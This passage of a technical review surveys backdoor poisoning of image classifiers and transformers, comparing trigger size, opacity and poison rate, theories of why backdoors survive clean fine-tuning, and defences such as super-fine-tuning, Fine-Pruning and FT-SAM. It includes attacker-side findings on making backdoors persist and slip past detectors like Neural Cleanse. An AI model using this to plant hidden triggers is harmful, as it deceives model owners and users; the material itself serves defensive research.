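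The experiments started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, with nearly all the layers frozen. In ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, only the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, were trained. AlexNet did not learn the backdoor when only its last layer was trained, so its last three layers were trained instead.

Clean accuracy fell slightly on all four networks, and it fell further as the poison rate rose. At a 2% poison rate, it dropped from 96.88% to 96.56% on ResNet-152 and from 85.17% to 84.40% on AlexNet, the largest drop on CIFAR-10.

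Trigger size had a large effect on attack success. With a black square in the bottom right corner and a 1% poison rate, widening the square from 6% to 8% raised success on ResNet-152 from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest square, the poison rate made little difference. Abad and colleagues conclude that size matters more than the poison rate. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the square's area and the poison rate both varied by a factor of four.

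Position and colour had no consistent effect. Small squares worked less well in the middle of CIFAR-10 images than in the corners, perhaps because the object is usually in the middle. With the largest square, position hardly mattered. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs are less centred, triggers worked mainly in the middle. On GoogLeNet, small white squares worked better than small black ones. AlexNet failed to learn most of the squares but did learn some in the middle of CIFAR-10 images.

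Later results also favour large triggers, but part of their advantage can appear even in networks without a backdoor. *BadBone* (2026) describes attacks on pretrained networks that users adapt by learning a change to the input image instead of retraining the weights. Larger triggers usually worked better, with attack success of up to 98%. But networks without a backdoor also sent more images to the target class when the trigger was larger, 13.46% at size 5 and 17.02% at size 10. Position again mattered little. In an attack meant to cause any misclassification, a trigger in the centre raised the error rate by 42.02 points and one in the corner raised it by 41.50.

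A tiny trigger can also work if there is enough poison. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes an attack that changes one CIFAR-10 pixel by 75 on a 0-to-255 scale. The experimenters set each attack's poison rate to the lowest value that gave about 90% success. The failure of small squares in the 2023 experiment therefore does not show that small triggers fail in general.

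### Opacity during training and at test time

Truong and colleagues varied the opacity of the sine wave and the low-variance overlay in another 432 runs. Higher opacity could raise attack success considerably, but the attacks worked best when the pattern was plainly visible. When the opacity was high enough, retraining on clean images did not always remove these backdoors.

At an opacity of 1, the pattern completely covers the photograph, so every triggered image is identical and the attack success rate can only be 0% or 100%. It was 0% in one setting. A 100% success rate after retraining may not be due to the poison, because even a network without a backdoor must assign that image to some class, which could be the attacker's target.

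More recent work seems at first to contradict the finding that stronger triggers work better. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on two CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes and automobiles, with 5% of the images poisoned. They varied the training strength of a two-by-two corner trigger but kept its test strength fixed. As the training trigger got stronger, average attack success over 25 runs rose and then fell, while clean accuracy increased.

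They explain this with a simpler model, a linear classifier trained with squared loss. The weight it gives to a trigger of training strength $\alpha$ is approximately

$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison rate. A strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to fit that a small weight is enough. If the attacker then uses a weaker trigger at test time, that small weight does not push the image far enough towards the target class. The push is the weight multiplied by the test strength. Setting all three constants to 1 gives:

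| Training strength | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the trigger | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Push with a test strength of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Push when test and training strengths match | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The values in the last row keep rising, so the two findings are compatible if the 2020 experiment used the same opacity in training and testing. An attacker who can only use a faint trigger at test time should not train with a very strong one.

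A trigger that is faint in training and strong at test time works well, as earlier experiments with attacks on faces and CIFAR images showed. Yang and colleagues tested this with their checkerboard trigger and 20 poisoned images. Attack success was 37.47% when they changed pixel values by at most 4 in both training and testing, and 95.92% when they raised the limit to 10 at test time only.

### More poison does not always help

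Truong and colleagues tested NasNet with trucks as the target class. The sine wave was extremely effective even when they poisoned only 2% of the class, or about 60 images. The square placed at random positions worked only moderately well, even at very high poison rates. So the number of images an attacker needs depends heavily on the trigger.

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran ten attacks under the same protocol in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Four of them appear below, all on ResNet-18. The two "Adap" attacks are designed to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group in the network's features.

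| Attack | CIFAR-10, 5% poison | CIFAR-10, 0.3% poison | CIFAR-100, 5% poison | CIFAR-100, 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 94.8% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 92.2% | 66.7% | 3.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 82.0% |

BadNets and the blended attack behave as the earlier experiments would suggest, but the two Adap attacks do not. Both Adap attacks were much more successful with less poison on CIFAR-10, but more successful with more poison on CIFAR-100. The paper's table gives no spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain part of this, but a gap of 62 points is hard to dismiss. More poison evidently does not always make a stronger backdoor when the attack is designed to hide it.

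Most attacks in this comparison reduced clean accuracy only slightly, as in the older work. WaNet was an exception. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 73.3% without poison to 66.8% at a 5% poison rate and 66.6% at 0.3%. Since the drop is nearly the same at both rates, the number of false labels cannot be the main cause.

### Vision transformers

Tajalli and colleagues trained a transformer, ViT-Small, and two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The 2020 and 2023 experiments did not include a transformer. The table shows attack success at a 5% poison rate. BppAttack makes its trigger by reducing the number of colour levels in an image.

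| Attack | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Narcissus | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |

The choice of network matters more for subtle triggers than for conspicuous ones. The transformer learned the patch, the overlay and the optimised trigger as well as the other networks did, but it barely learned the warp or the colour change. This fits an earlier finding by Abad and colleagues, who got at most 59% attack success with WaNet at a 2% poison rate, while BadNets reached 99%.

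Their claim that larger networks are more vulnerable has less support. It was based on four networks that differed in many ways besides size. In the newer table, the transformer is the least vulnerable network for some attacks and the most vulnerable for Adap-Blend, so the ranking of networks depends on the attack.

An unpoisoned ViT-Small scored only 80.62% on clean images, compared with 94.7% for ResNet-18. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with CCT, a compact transformer with a clean accuracy of 88.35%. The checkerboard succeeded on CCT 50.23% of the time with 20 poisoned images and 76.06% with 100. They explain this by saying that CIFAR-10 is too small to train transformers well, and a further test fits that explanation. When they fine-tuned whole pretrained networks on a 100-class part of ImageNet, the transformer Swin-T reached 79.21% attack success, compared with 82.13% for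 ResNet-50. But weak training cannot be the whole explanation, because ViT-Small learned BadNets perfectly despite its low accuracy.

Larger transformers can need more poison too. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines ready-made backdoored ViT-B-16 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. At a 1% poison rate, some had attack success rates of only 40% to 70%.

### Training choices that affect the comparisons

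Keeping the recipe fixed makes the networks in one experiment comparable, but the recipe may suit some triggers or networks better than others. The 2020 results for ResNet-50 come from a classifier that labelled at most 74% of clean images correctly. Truong and colleagues say their accuracies are below the best published ones because the networks trained on only about 60% of the data, but NasNet reached 93% on the same images, so that cannot be the main reason for ResNet-50's low accuracy. With the sine wave, ResNet-50 also improved from 69% to 74% during clean retraining, so it was apparently undertrained. The same retraining might change the weights of a well-trained network less and remove less of the backdoor.

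Pretrained weights matter mainly when the owner freezes them. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compare a model with fixed features to one that can learn a feature for the trigger. Let $\pi$ be the share of source-class images that the attacker poisons and $\alpha$ the trigger's strength. With fixed features, the poison gives the trigger a weight proportional to $\pi\alpha$. A triggered test image is shifted by $\alpha$, so the push towards the target class is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. The second model learns a detector that responds to the square of the trigger's strength. Its weight grows with $\pi\alpha^2$ and its response with $\alpha^2$, which makes the push proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the push constant, the attacker therefore needs

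$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ with fixed features,} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ with learned features.}$$

If the attacker poisons a sixteenth as many images, the trigger must be four times as strong in the first case but only twice as strong in the second. Much of their CIFAR evidence uses artificial data with the same averages and covariances as ship and bird images. They also trained a neural network both ways, and it needed a weaker trigger when it could learn its own features, at every poison rate.

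This may explain why small squares so often failed in the 2023 experiment, where most layers were frozen. The AlexNet results are consistent with this, since attack success jumped once Abad and colleagues let the network's whole classifying part change. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when training from scratch, although AlexNet still started from ImageNet weights. WaNet allows a rough comparison at the same 2% poison rate on CIFAR-10. Its attack success reached 95.3% in the ResNet-18 of Tajalli and colleagues, but at most 59% in the mostly frozen networks.

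Data augmentation could change the results for position, as the corner pattern in the label-consistent attack showed. Truong and colleagues mention no augmentation, but their test of moving the square from image to image gives some idea of its effect. This lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 by 13 to 24 percentage points, depending on the network.

Their early stopping rule is harder to account for. Training ended when validation accuracy had not improved for five epochs, which took an average of 14.6 epochs for ResNet-50, 17.35 for NasNet and 26.5 for NasNet-Mobile. The rule did not depend on how well a network had learned the trigger, so some networks may have stopped training while they were still learning it. Differences between networks could therefore come from the length of training instead of their design. It is also unclear whether the backdoors that faded within a few epochs would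 have lasted longer if the networks had finished learning them.

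## A theory of backdoor forgetting and its test on CIFAR-10

Clean training weakened some backdoors within a few epochs and hardly changed others. Li and colleagues looked for a rule that explains this difference. They proved that, for a simple kind of loss, enough clean training always returns a poisoned model to the clean one, and that the upper limit on how long this takes rises with the poison rate. When they repeatedly updated poisoned CIFAR-10 networks, the backdoors did fade, but they faded sooner with heavier poisoning, the opposite of the trend in the upper limit.

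### How far poison moves a model

Li and colleagues treat training on poisoned data as minimising a mixture of two losses:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \rho\, L_p(\theta) + (1-\rho)\, L_b(\theta).$$

Here $\rho$ is the poison rate, $L_b$ is the average loss on clean images, and $L_p$ is the average loss on triggered images with the target label. The weights $\theta_b$ minimise the clean loss, and the weights $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ minimise the mixture.

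The main assumption is that both losses are strongly convex. Such a loss is shaped like a bowl: it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount $\sigma$ in every direction, so it has exactly one lowest point. At $\theta_b$ the clean loss is flat, and only the poison pushes the weights away, with a gradient of $\rho\nabla L_p(\theta_b)$. The curvature of the mixture limits how far this push can move them:

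$$\lVert \theta_{\text{mix}} - \theta_b \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\rho\,\lVert \nabla L_p(\theta_b) \rVert}{\rho\,\sigma_p + (1-\rho)\,\sigma_b}.$$

For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ might have a clean loss of $\theta^2/2$ and a poison loss of $2(\theta-10)^2$. The clean solution is 0, and training on poison alone would give 10. The curvatures are 1 and 4, and the poison gradient at the clean solution has size 40, so the bound is $40\rho/(1+3\rho)$. The poisoned solution here lies exactly that far from the clean one.

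The theorem concerns an owner who starts from $\theta_{\text{mix}}$ and fine-tunes on clean images from the original distribution, with a learning rate of $1/(\sigma_b t)$ at step $t$. The weights come within $\varepsilon$ of the clean solution in

$$\frac{\rho\,\gamma_p}{\varepsilon\,\big(\rho\,\sigma_p + (1-\rho)\,\sigma_b\big)}$$

steps. The constant $\gamma_p$ stands in for the size of the poison gradient, so this is simply the distance bound divided by $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the one-weight model gives:

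| Poison rate | Distance from the clean solution | Distance divided by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39 | 4 steps |
| 5% | 1.74 | 18 steps |
| 10% | 3.08 | 31 steps |
| 20% | 5.00 | 50 steps |
| 50% | 8.00 | 80 steps |

Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would need 13 steps at 1% poison and 42 at 50%, so the poison rate matters there too, but less.

The proof has some weak points. It assumes that the poisoned model starts further than $(\gamma_b/\sigma_b)^2$ from the clean one, where $\gamma_b$ limits how fast the clean gradient changes. That threshold is never below 1, so the first row of the table does not meet this assumption. For a model that starts closer, the proof gives a step count that no longer depends on the poison rate. The proof also takes a recursion that normally holds for squared distances and applies it to plain distances, which affects the step counts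 but not the distance bound. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a heavily poisoned model that recovers quickly would not contradict it, even if the loss were convex.

A model's distance from the clean one is also an imperfect measure of its backdoor. In a linear classifier whose weights lie within $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones, a trigger can still shift the score by up to $\varepsilon$ times its own size. Flynn and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a convex loss, the poisoned solution returns to the clean one as the training trigger becomes extremely strong, but an equally strong trigger may still succeed at test time. Closeness to the clean model therefore rules out a backdoor only if $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the trigger.

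### Why a deep network may keep its backdoor

When the loss on clean data is strongly convex, it has one minimum, and training leads there from any starting point, but a large network's loss has many minima, some with backdoors. A model with two weights shows how a backdoor can survive clean training. Suppose its score for "deer" is $a$ times the amount of brown fur plus $b$ times the brightness of a corner block. If no clean image contains the block, the clean loss is the same for every value of $b$, so clean training adjusts $a$ and leaves $b$ where the attacker put it.

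Clean images can also stop pushing on the weights simply because the network already fits them, just as a stamp on an easily recognised deer has little effect in a clean-label attack. To see what this does to a backdoor, let $g_b$ and $g_p$ be the gradients of the clean and backdoor losses and $H_p$ the curvature of the backdoor loss. One clean step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by about

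$$-\eta\, g_p^\top g_b \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_b^\top H_p\, g_b.$$

A rise in this loss weakens the backdoor. The first term is zero if the two gradients are at right angles, and both terms are zero if the clean gradient is zero. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses the first term to study language-model agents. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies image-text models, uses the curvature and the angle between the gradients to bound the forgetting from one training step on clean data. Both arguments hold even if the loss is not convex.

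Measurements on larger photographs fit this account. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that in ImageNet classifiers, the channels that carry conventional backdoors contribute very little when the network processes clean images.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that an attacker can rewrite any network as a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and has a gradient of zero for every loss. The rewritten network corrects errors in its own weights, so changing any single weight does not affect its output. Gradient descent therefore never alters the network or removes its backdoor, however long the owner trains. This rules out a general theorem that fine-tuning removes backdoors. But the attacker must supply the finished weights, and an owner who finds that training changes nothing has good reason to be suspicious.

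The two-weight model exaggerates in the other direction. Most training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually erase $b$. The effect is small at Li and colleagues' default settings. If each update covers 25,000 images in batches of 512, weight decay would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by about 17% over 15 updates. Real photographs also sometimes have bright corners, so clean images do produce some gradient on a detector for the block.

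The model of Seddik and Seddik suggests what effect that pressure might have. Its trigger detector has a direction $u$, which determines what it responds to, and an output weight $\beta$. Although they do not study forgetting, their equations imply that clean training drives $\beta$ to zero. The gradient on $u$ is proportional to $\beta$, so it also shrinks to zero. The model would stop responding to the trigger, but its detector would still point partly towards it.

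### What the loss landscape shows

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied networks that can solve the same task in two ways. They added a three-by-three box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position revealed the class, and later fine-tuned the networks on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the networks kept using the box, and accuracy on images with boxes stayed high along the straight line between the old and new weights. With a large learning rate, the line crossed a region of high loss, and the networks stopped using the box.

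Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, measured losses along the same kind of line for four backdoored networks. Clean loss fell from the poisoned weights to the fine-tuned weights, but backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Further along the line, past the fine-tuned weights, backdoor loss rose substantially with little harm to clean loss. They explain this by assuming that the poisoned weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so going twice as far raises it four times as much. On this view, fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

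Their own results show that networks are not always trapped. After plain fine-tuning on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, attack success fell only from 99.92% to 96.11% for the blended attack, but from 89.73% to 17.1% for WaNet, one of the attacks whose backdoor loss had stayed low along the line. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning easily pushes ordinary backdoored models out of the backdoor region. They plotted this only for BadNets, the attack on which both groups agree. In their plot, attack success fell almost to zero along the line while clean loss and accuracy stayed nearly constant. This is direct evidence that a network has equally good clean solutions with and without a backdoor, and that fine-tuning can sometimes move it from one to the other.

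A sharper minimum may be easier to leave. In *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) measured the largest curvature of the clean loss in backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and found it higher than in a clean network. For BadNets, fine-tuning the whole network on about 500 clean images for 100 epochs lowered the curvature from 573.8 to 4.42 and attack success from 100% to 4.87%. Fine-tuning only the last layer left curvature at 556.1 and attack success at 98.27%. They conclude that reaching a smoother minimum removes the backdoor. But full fine-tuning also cut clean accuracy from 92.96% to 85.92%, so the network had changed in many ways, and smoothness may not be the cause.

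A backdoored network can have little left to learn from clean images after one epoch of fine-tuning. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker writes a backdoor directly into a network's fully connected layers, and the owner then fine-tunes the network on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. A small convolutional network's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in the first epoch, close to the 80.2% it had before the attack. Its attack success stayed above 99% for all 20 epochs. In the same test, attack success on a ResNet-18 fell from 93.5% to 40.3%, so the network's design also matters.

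### Fifteen updates with drifting colours

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, for 80 epochs on half of the CIFAR-10 training images, then updated it 15 times on images with drifting hues. Each update ran for five epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01 and used images with hues shifted a further 2% of the way around the colour wheel, reaching 30% by the last update. They planted BadNets, the blended attack or WaNet at a 10% poison rate, either in the initial training or in the first update, and never poisoned the data again. They averaged results over five networks. In most experiments, they required a backdoor planted in the initial model to start with at least 99% attack success.

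They measure persistence by "survivability", the number of later updates with attack success above 50%. They count at most 14 updates so that they can compare the two planting times. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) defines a similar measure, the "absorption lifespan", which counts honest training steps instead of updates. It treats a backdoor as eradicated once success falls below the threshold, although the backdoor may still work on many images.

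All three backdoors faded while clean accuracy held steady. Partial fading also hid all three from Neural Cleanse, which flags a model when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The freshly poisoned models scored between 2.44 and 3.35, but after a single clean update they scored between 0.87 and 1.52. Lowering the detector's required success rate for a candidate trigger to 50% made it flag clean models as well.

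Backdoors planted in the initial training usually outlasted those planted in an update. Li and colleagues suggest that training from scratch spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. But the initial training went through the poisoned images 80 times and the update only five, so longer exposure could explain the difference. Poisoning two or five updates in a row also generally made a backdoor last longer, though not for every attack.

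More visible triggers lasted longer. Survivability rose when Li and colleagues enlarged the BadNets patch, made the blended overlay more opaque or strengthened the WaNet warp. WaNet, the least visible of the three attacks, also faded soonest, but this is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each attack because the attacks differ in other ways. The trend holds only for the strengths tested, and Flynn and colleagues' result suggests that it could reverse for very strong triggers.

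Larger shifts in hue, brightness or saturation made backdoors fade faster. The theorem does not cover these shifts because it assumes that the clean images come from the original distribution. A plausible reason for the faster fading, based on the gradient argument, is that a network makes more mistakes on unfamiliar colours, so training on those images changes its weights more. Part of the effect could also come from testing the trigger on altered images. Measuring how a frozen model's attack success changes as colours drift would separate the two effects, but Li and colleagues report only how its clean accuracy falls.

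Li and colleagues connect the drift result to earlier work in which networks forgot an old task faster when the new one was less like it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite research that found nearly the opposite, that more closely aligned tasks cause more forgetting. For complete removal, they require the new training to align with the backdoor task and stay orthogonal to the clean one. The two views are compatible if forgetting requires new training to use the same features as the old task but produce different outputs, which plain fine-tuning on clean images does only by accident.

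### Why more poison can make a backdoor fade sooner

As the poison rate rose from zero, survivability first increased, then fell, and eventually reached zero for all three attacks. The theorem's step limit only rises with the poison rate, so it does not predict this decline.

The rising part may come from lightly poisoned models that started with weak backdoors. The runs that varied the poison rate were exempt from the requirement of 99% initial success, and a backdoor that starts near 50% cannot last long by this measure.

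Independent experiments support the falling part. Min and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned CIFAR-10 networks and found that this removed the backdoor at poison rates of 10% and 20% but largely failed at 5% and below. At 1%, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 99.83% for BadNets and from 98.12% to 82.36% for the blended attack. Plots of the network's features suggest a reason. At 10%, images carrying the blended trigger formed a separate group, which fine-tuning could easily detach from the target class. At 1%, they were mixed in with real images of that class. In Wei and colleagues' tests, however, the blended attack survived fine-tuning at a 10% poison rate.

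Lubana and colleagues' results with boxes suggest another possible cause. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on 2,500 images without boxes, then tested them on images where the box no longer matched the rest of the picture. The table shows how often the networks still classified these images by the box. Guessing would match the box about 10% of the time.

| Training images with a box | Small learning rate | Medium learning rate |
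|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90.1% | 83.4% |
| 70% | 91.1% | 78.6% |
| 80% | 90.9% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 90.7% | 46.6% |

When every original training image had a box, further training changed how the network made its decisions, even at a small learning rate. Lubana and colleagues explain that such a network has learned nothing about the objects, so it must change a great deal to classify images without boxes. A heavily poisoned network may likewise have more left to learn from clean data. The comparison is loose, because the images with boxes had correct labels and made up a far larger share of the training set than most attackers could poison.

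### Learning rates that speed up forgetting

Increasing each update from five epochs to 20 shortened survivability in most cases, but only slightly, as one would expect if the network had already fitted the clean images. A higher learning rate worked much better. At a constant rate of 0.5, no backdoor survived even one update by the 50% measure, but clean accuracy fell from 92% for the initial model to 60% after 15 updates.

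The single-step approximation helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.5 multiplies the first term by 50 and the curvature term by 2,500, so large steps can raise the backdoor loss even when the clean and backdoor gradients are at right angles. Weight decay also becomes stronger, and by the same calculation as before, it would shrink an idle weight by about 46% in one update.

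Li and colleagues' analysis favours a learning rate that starts high and then falls. In practice, they used a schedule that rises from zero to 0.5 and returns to zero within each update. Survivability dropped to zero in most cases, including when the attacker had poisoned several updates in a row, and clean accuracy was 91% after 15 updates. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a learning rate of 0.1 removed backdoors almost at once and combining high and low rates preserved accuracy.

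Large training steps probably weaken backdoors by damaging much of the network, which then relearns the task. *BaDExpert* (2023) found that clean fine-tuning weakened CIFAR-10 backdoors most when it started at a high learning rate. Clean accuracy fell to about 0% in the first epoch or two, then recovered to a level that depended on the number of clean images. The model owner in Li and colleagues' setup has up to 25,000 labelled images for each update, far more than the few hundred or few thousand that most repair methods assume.

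## Comparisons of fine-tuning as a way to remove backdoors

Fine-tuning at a high learning rate can weaken a backdoor within a few epochs, but researchers have disagreed about whether owners can rely on ordinary fine-tuning. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) considered it insufficient by itself, so in *Fine-Pruning* they deleted some neurons before fine-tuning. Sha, He and colleagues (2022) called their paper *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, though the results conflict much less than that title suggests.

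### Where plain fine-tuning worked and where it failed

Fine-Pruning deletes the neurons that respond least to clean images, then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean images. Liu and colleagues tested the method on three backdoored networks. It removed the backdoor completely in most cases when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer. The success rate of an attack meant to cause any wrong answer on traffic signs fell from 99% to 29%.

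The Fine-Pruning paper also tested an attacker who expects the pruning and hides the backdoor in neurons that clean images use. Fine-Pruning reduced this attack's success on traffic signs from 90% to 37%. Fine-tuning alone generally worked as well, probably because hiding the backdoor in those neurons also exposes it to fine-tuning.

Sha and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of backdoored networks, and the outcome depended on what the network would be used for. When they added a classifier for STL-10, another photograph collection, to a backdoored feature extractor trained on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time if only the classifier was trained, but 12.7% of the time after one epoch of training the whole network. When they gave a backdoored CIFAR-100 classifier a new last layer and retrained it on CIFAR-10, the success rate of BadNets fell from 94.5% to 22.1% over 100 epochs.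 But when the model kept its original task, the blended attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 97.8% of the time, even after 100 epochs of fine-tuning on a clean version of the whole training set.

Earlier reports that fine-tuning failed to remove backdoors, including that of Liu and colleagues, concerned models that kept their original task. A later group noted this and also found plain fine-tuning unreliable in that case. Fine-tuning on a new task probably helps because the network has more to learn, so more of its weights change.

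The learning rate also affects whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Sha and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning uses the same small rate as the original training. In a separate test, backdoors persisted for 100 epochs at a rate of 0.0001 and faded gradually at 0.001. A rate of 0.1 removed them almost at once but also lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha and colleagues combine high and low learning rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. For about ten epochs, the learning rate repeatedly climbs from 0.0003 to 0.1 and drops back. After that, it peaks at only 0.001. The high rates are meant to erase the backdoor, and the low ones to restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the schedule lowered the success rate of the blended attack from 99.8% to 8.1%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%.

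The defense worked against all five attacks tested on models that kept their original task: BadNets, the blended attack, Input-Aware, WaNet and LF, which adds a smooth pattern. All five attacks mislabel the poisoned images, and the poison rate was always 10%, so the result does not cover clean-label attacks or lower poison rates.

The method also needs a lot of clean data. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the blended attack's success rate to 4.4%, but with 5,000 images the rate stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 helps when few images are available. This cut the blended attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 from 98.8% to 0.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

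### Sharpness-aware fine-tuning

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues looked for a method that works with fewer images. They first fine-tuned a network with a blended backdoor on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs, but attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The gradients were tiny, and most neurons' weights barely changed. They also compared each neuron's response to images with and without the trigger, and found that the neurons most affected by the trigger tended to have large weights.

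Their method, FT-SAM, shifts the weights temporarily before each update, in the direction that raises the loss on clean images. It solves

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the clean loss, $\epsilon$ is the temporary shift, $\rho$ limits its size, and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. If $g$ is the gradient of $L$ at $w$, the best shift is approximately

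$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\, g}{\lVert T_w\, g\rVert_2}.$$

For two weights of 2 and 0.5 with equal gradients of 1, and $\rho = 1$, the shifts are 1.94 and 0.12. The larger weight is four times as large as the smaller one and moves 16 times as far. FT-SAM then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones. A network that classifies clean images well may do badly after the shift, so the updates can still be large. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, FT-SAM reduced neuron weights overall and changed the largest ones most.

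### Results by trigger type

The table compares FT-SAM with other methods on the same CIFAR-10 task and network design, PreAct-ResNet18, at a 10% poison rate. Each of the three repair methods had 2,500 clean images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success, which is measured only on images from outside the target class. The Trojan attack computes a pattern to excite particular neurons, and SSBA adds a different faint pattern to each image.

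| Attack | Trigger | Before repair | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 91.82% / 93.79% | 90.29% / 1.70% | 91.77% / 0.84% | 92.21% / 1.63% |
| Trojan | computed pattern | 93.47% / 99.99% | 92.59% / 35.50% | 92.24% / 67.73% | 92.75% / 4.12% |
| Blended | overlay | 93.44% / 97.71% | 92.48% / 82.22% | 92.57% / 8.32% | 92.44% / 4.91% |
| LF | smooth pattern | 93.01% / 99.06% | 92.37% / 93.89% | 92.05% / 21.32% | 91.07% / 3.81% |
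| SSBA | faint, varies by image | 92.88% / 97.07% | 92.47% / 90.04% | 92.21% / 20.27% | 92.12% / 2.80% |
| Input-Aware | varies by image | 94.03% / 98.35% | 93.00% / 65.85% | 94.05% / 10.95% | 93.76% / 1.07% |
| WaNet | warp | 92.80% / 98.90% | 93.14% / 1.26% | 92.94% / 0.66% | 92.87% / 0.96% |
| Label-consistent | corner pattern, correct labels | 84.55% / 99.93% | 90.38% / 10.76% | 90.67% / 78.72% | 90.72% / 3.52% |
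| SIG | wave, correct labels | 84.49% / 97.87% | 90.47% / 5.74% | 90.81% / 7.06% | 91.16% / 0.80% |

Plain fine-tuning removed the patch and warp backdoors but left those triggered by faint, whole-image patterns almost intact. Its results can be erratic. After fine-tuning, the Trojan backdoor's success rate was 99.70% with 500 clean images, 35.50% with 2,500 and 99.61% with 5,000. Extra clean images should not protect a backdoor, so the 35.50% figure may be largely due to chance.

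The two clean-label attacks probably look easy to remove because of the poison rate. A rate of 10% poisons the whole target class, and at that rate Turner and colleagues' networks misclassified every clean image of the class. If the network here did the same but recognised 94% of images from the other nine classes, its clean accuracy would be 84.6%, almost exactly what the table shows before repair. Such a network has to learn the target class again during fine-tuning, which changes many weights. An attack that poisons a smaller part of the class leaves much less to relearn.

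The table also raises doubts about why Fine-Pruning works. In the network with the blended backdoor, pruning alone cut clean accuracy to 81.25% and left attack success at 99.31%. Fine-tuning the pruned network then cut attack success to 8.32%, while fine-tuning without pruning left it at 82.22%. The deleted neurons were evidently not essential to the backdoor. Pruning may have helped mainly by damaging the network, so that fine-tuning had more to repair. This explanation must be incomplete, because pruning made the outcome worse for the label-consistent and Trojan attacks.

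### Low poison rates and Feature Shift Tuning

The 10% poison rate also makes plain fine-tuning look more effective against BadNets than it is at lower rates. As described earlier, Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely fails at 5% and below. It also largely failed against the label-consistent attack with 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class, lowering the attack's success rate only from 99.16% to 94.83%.

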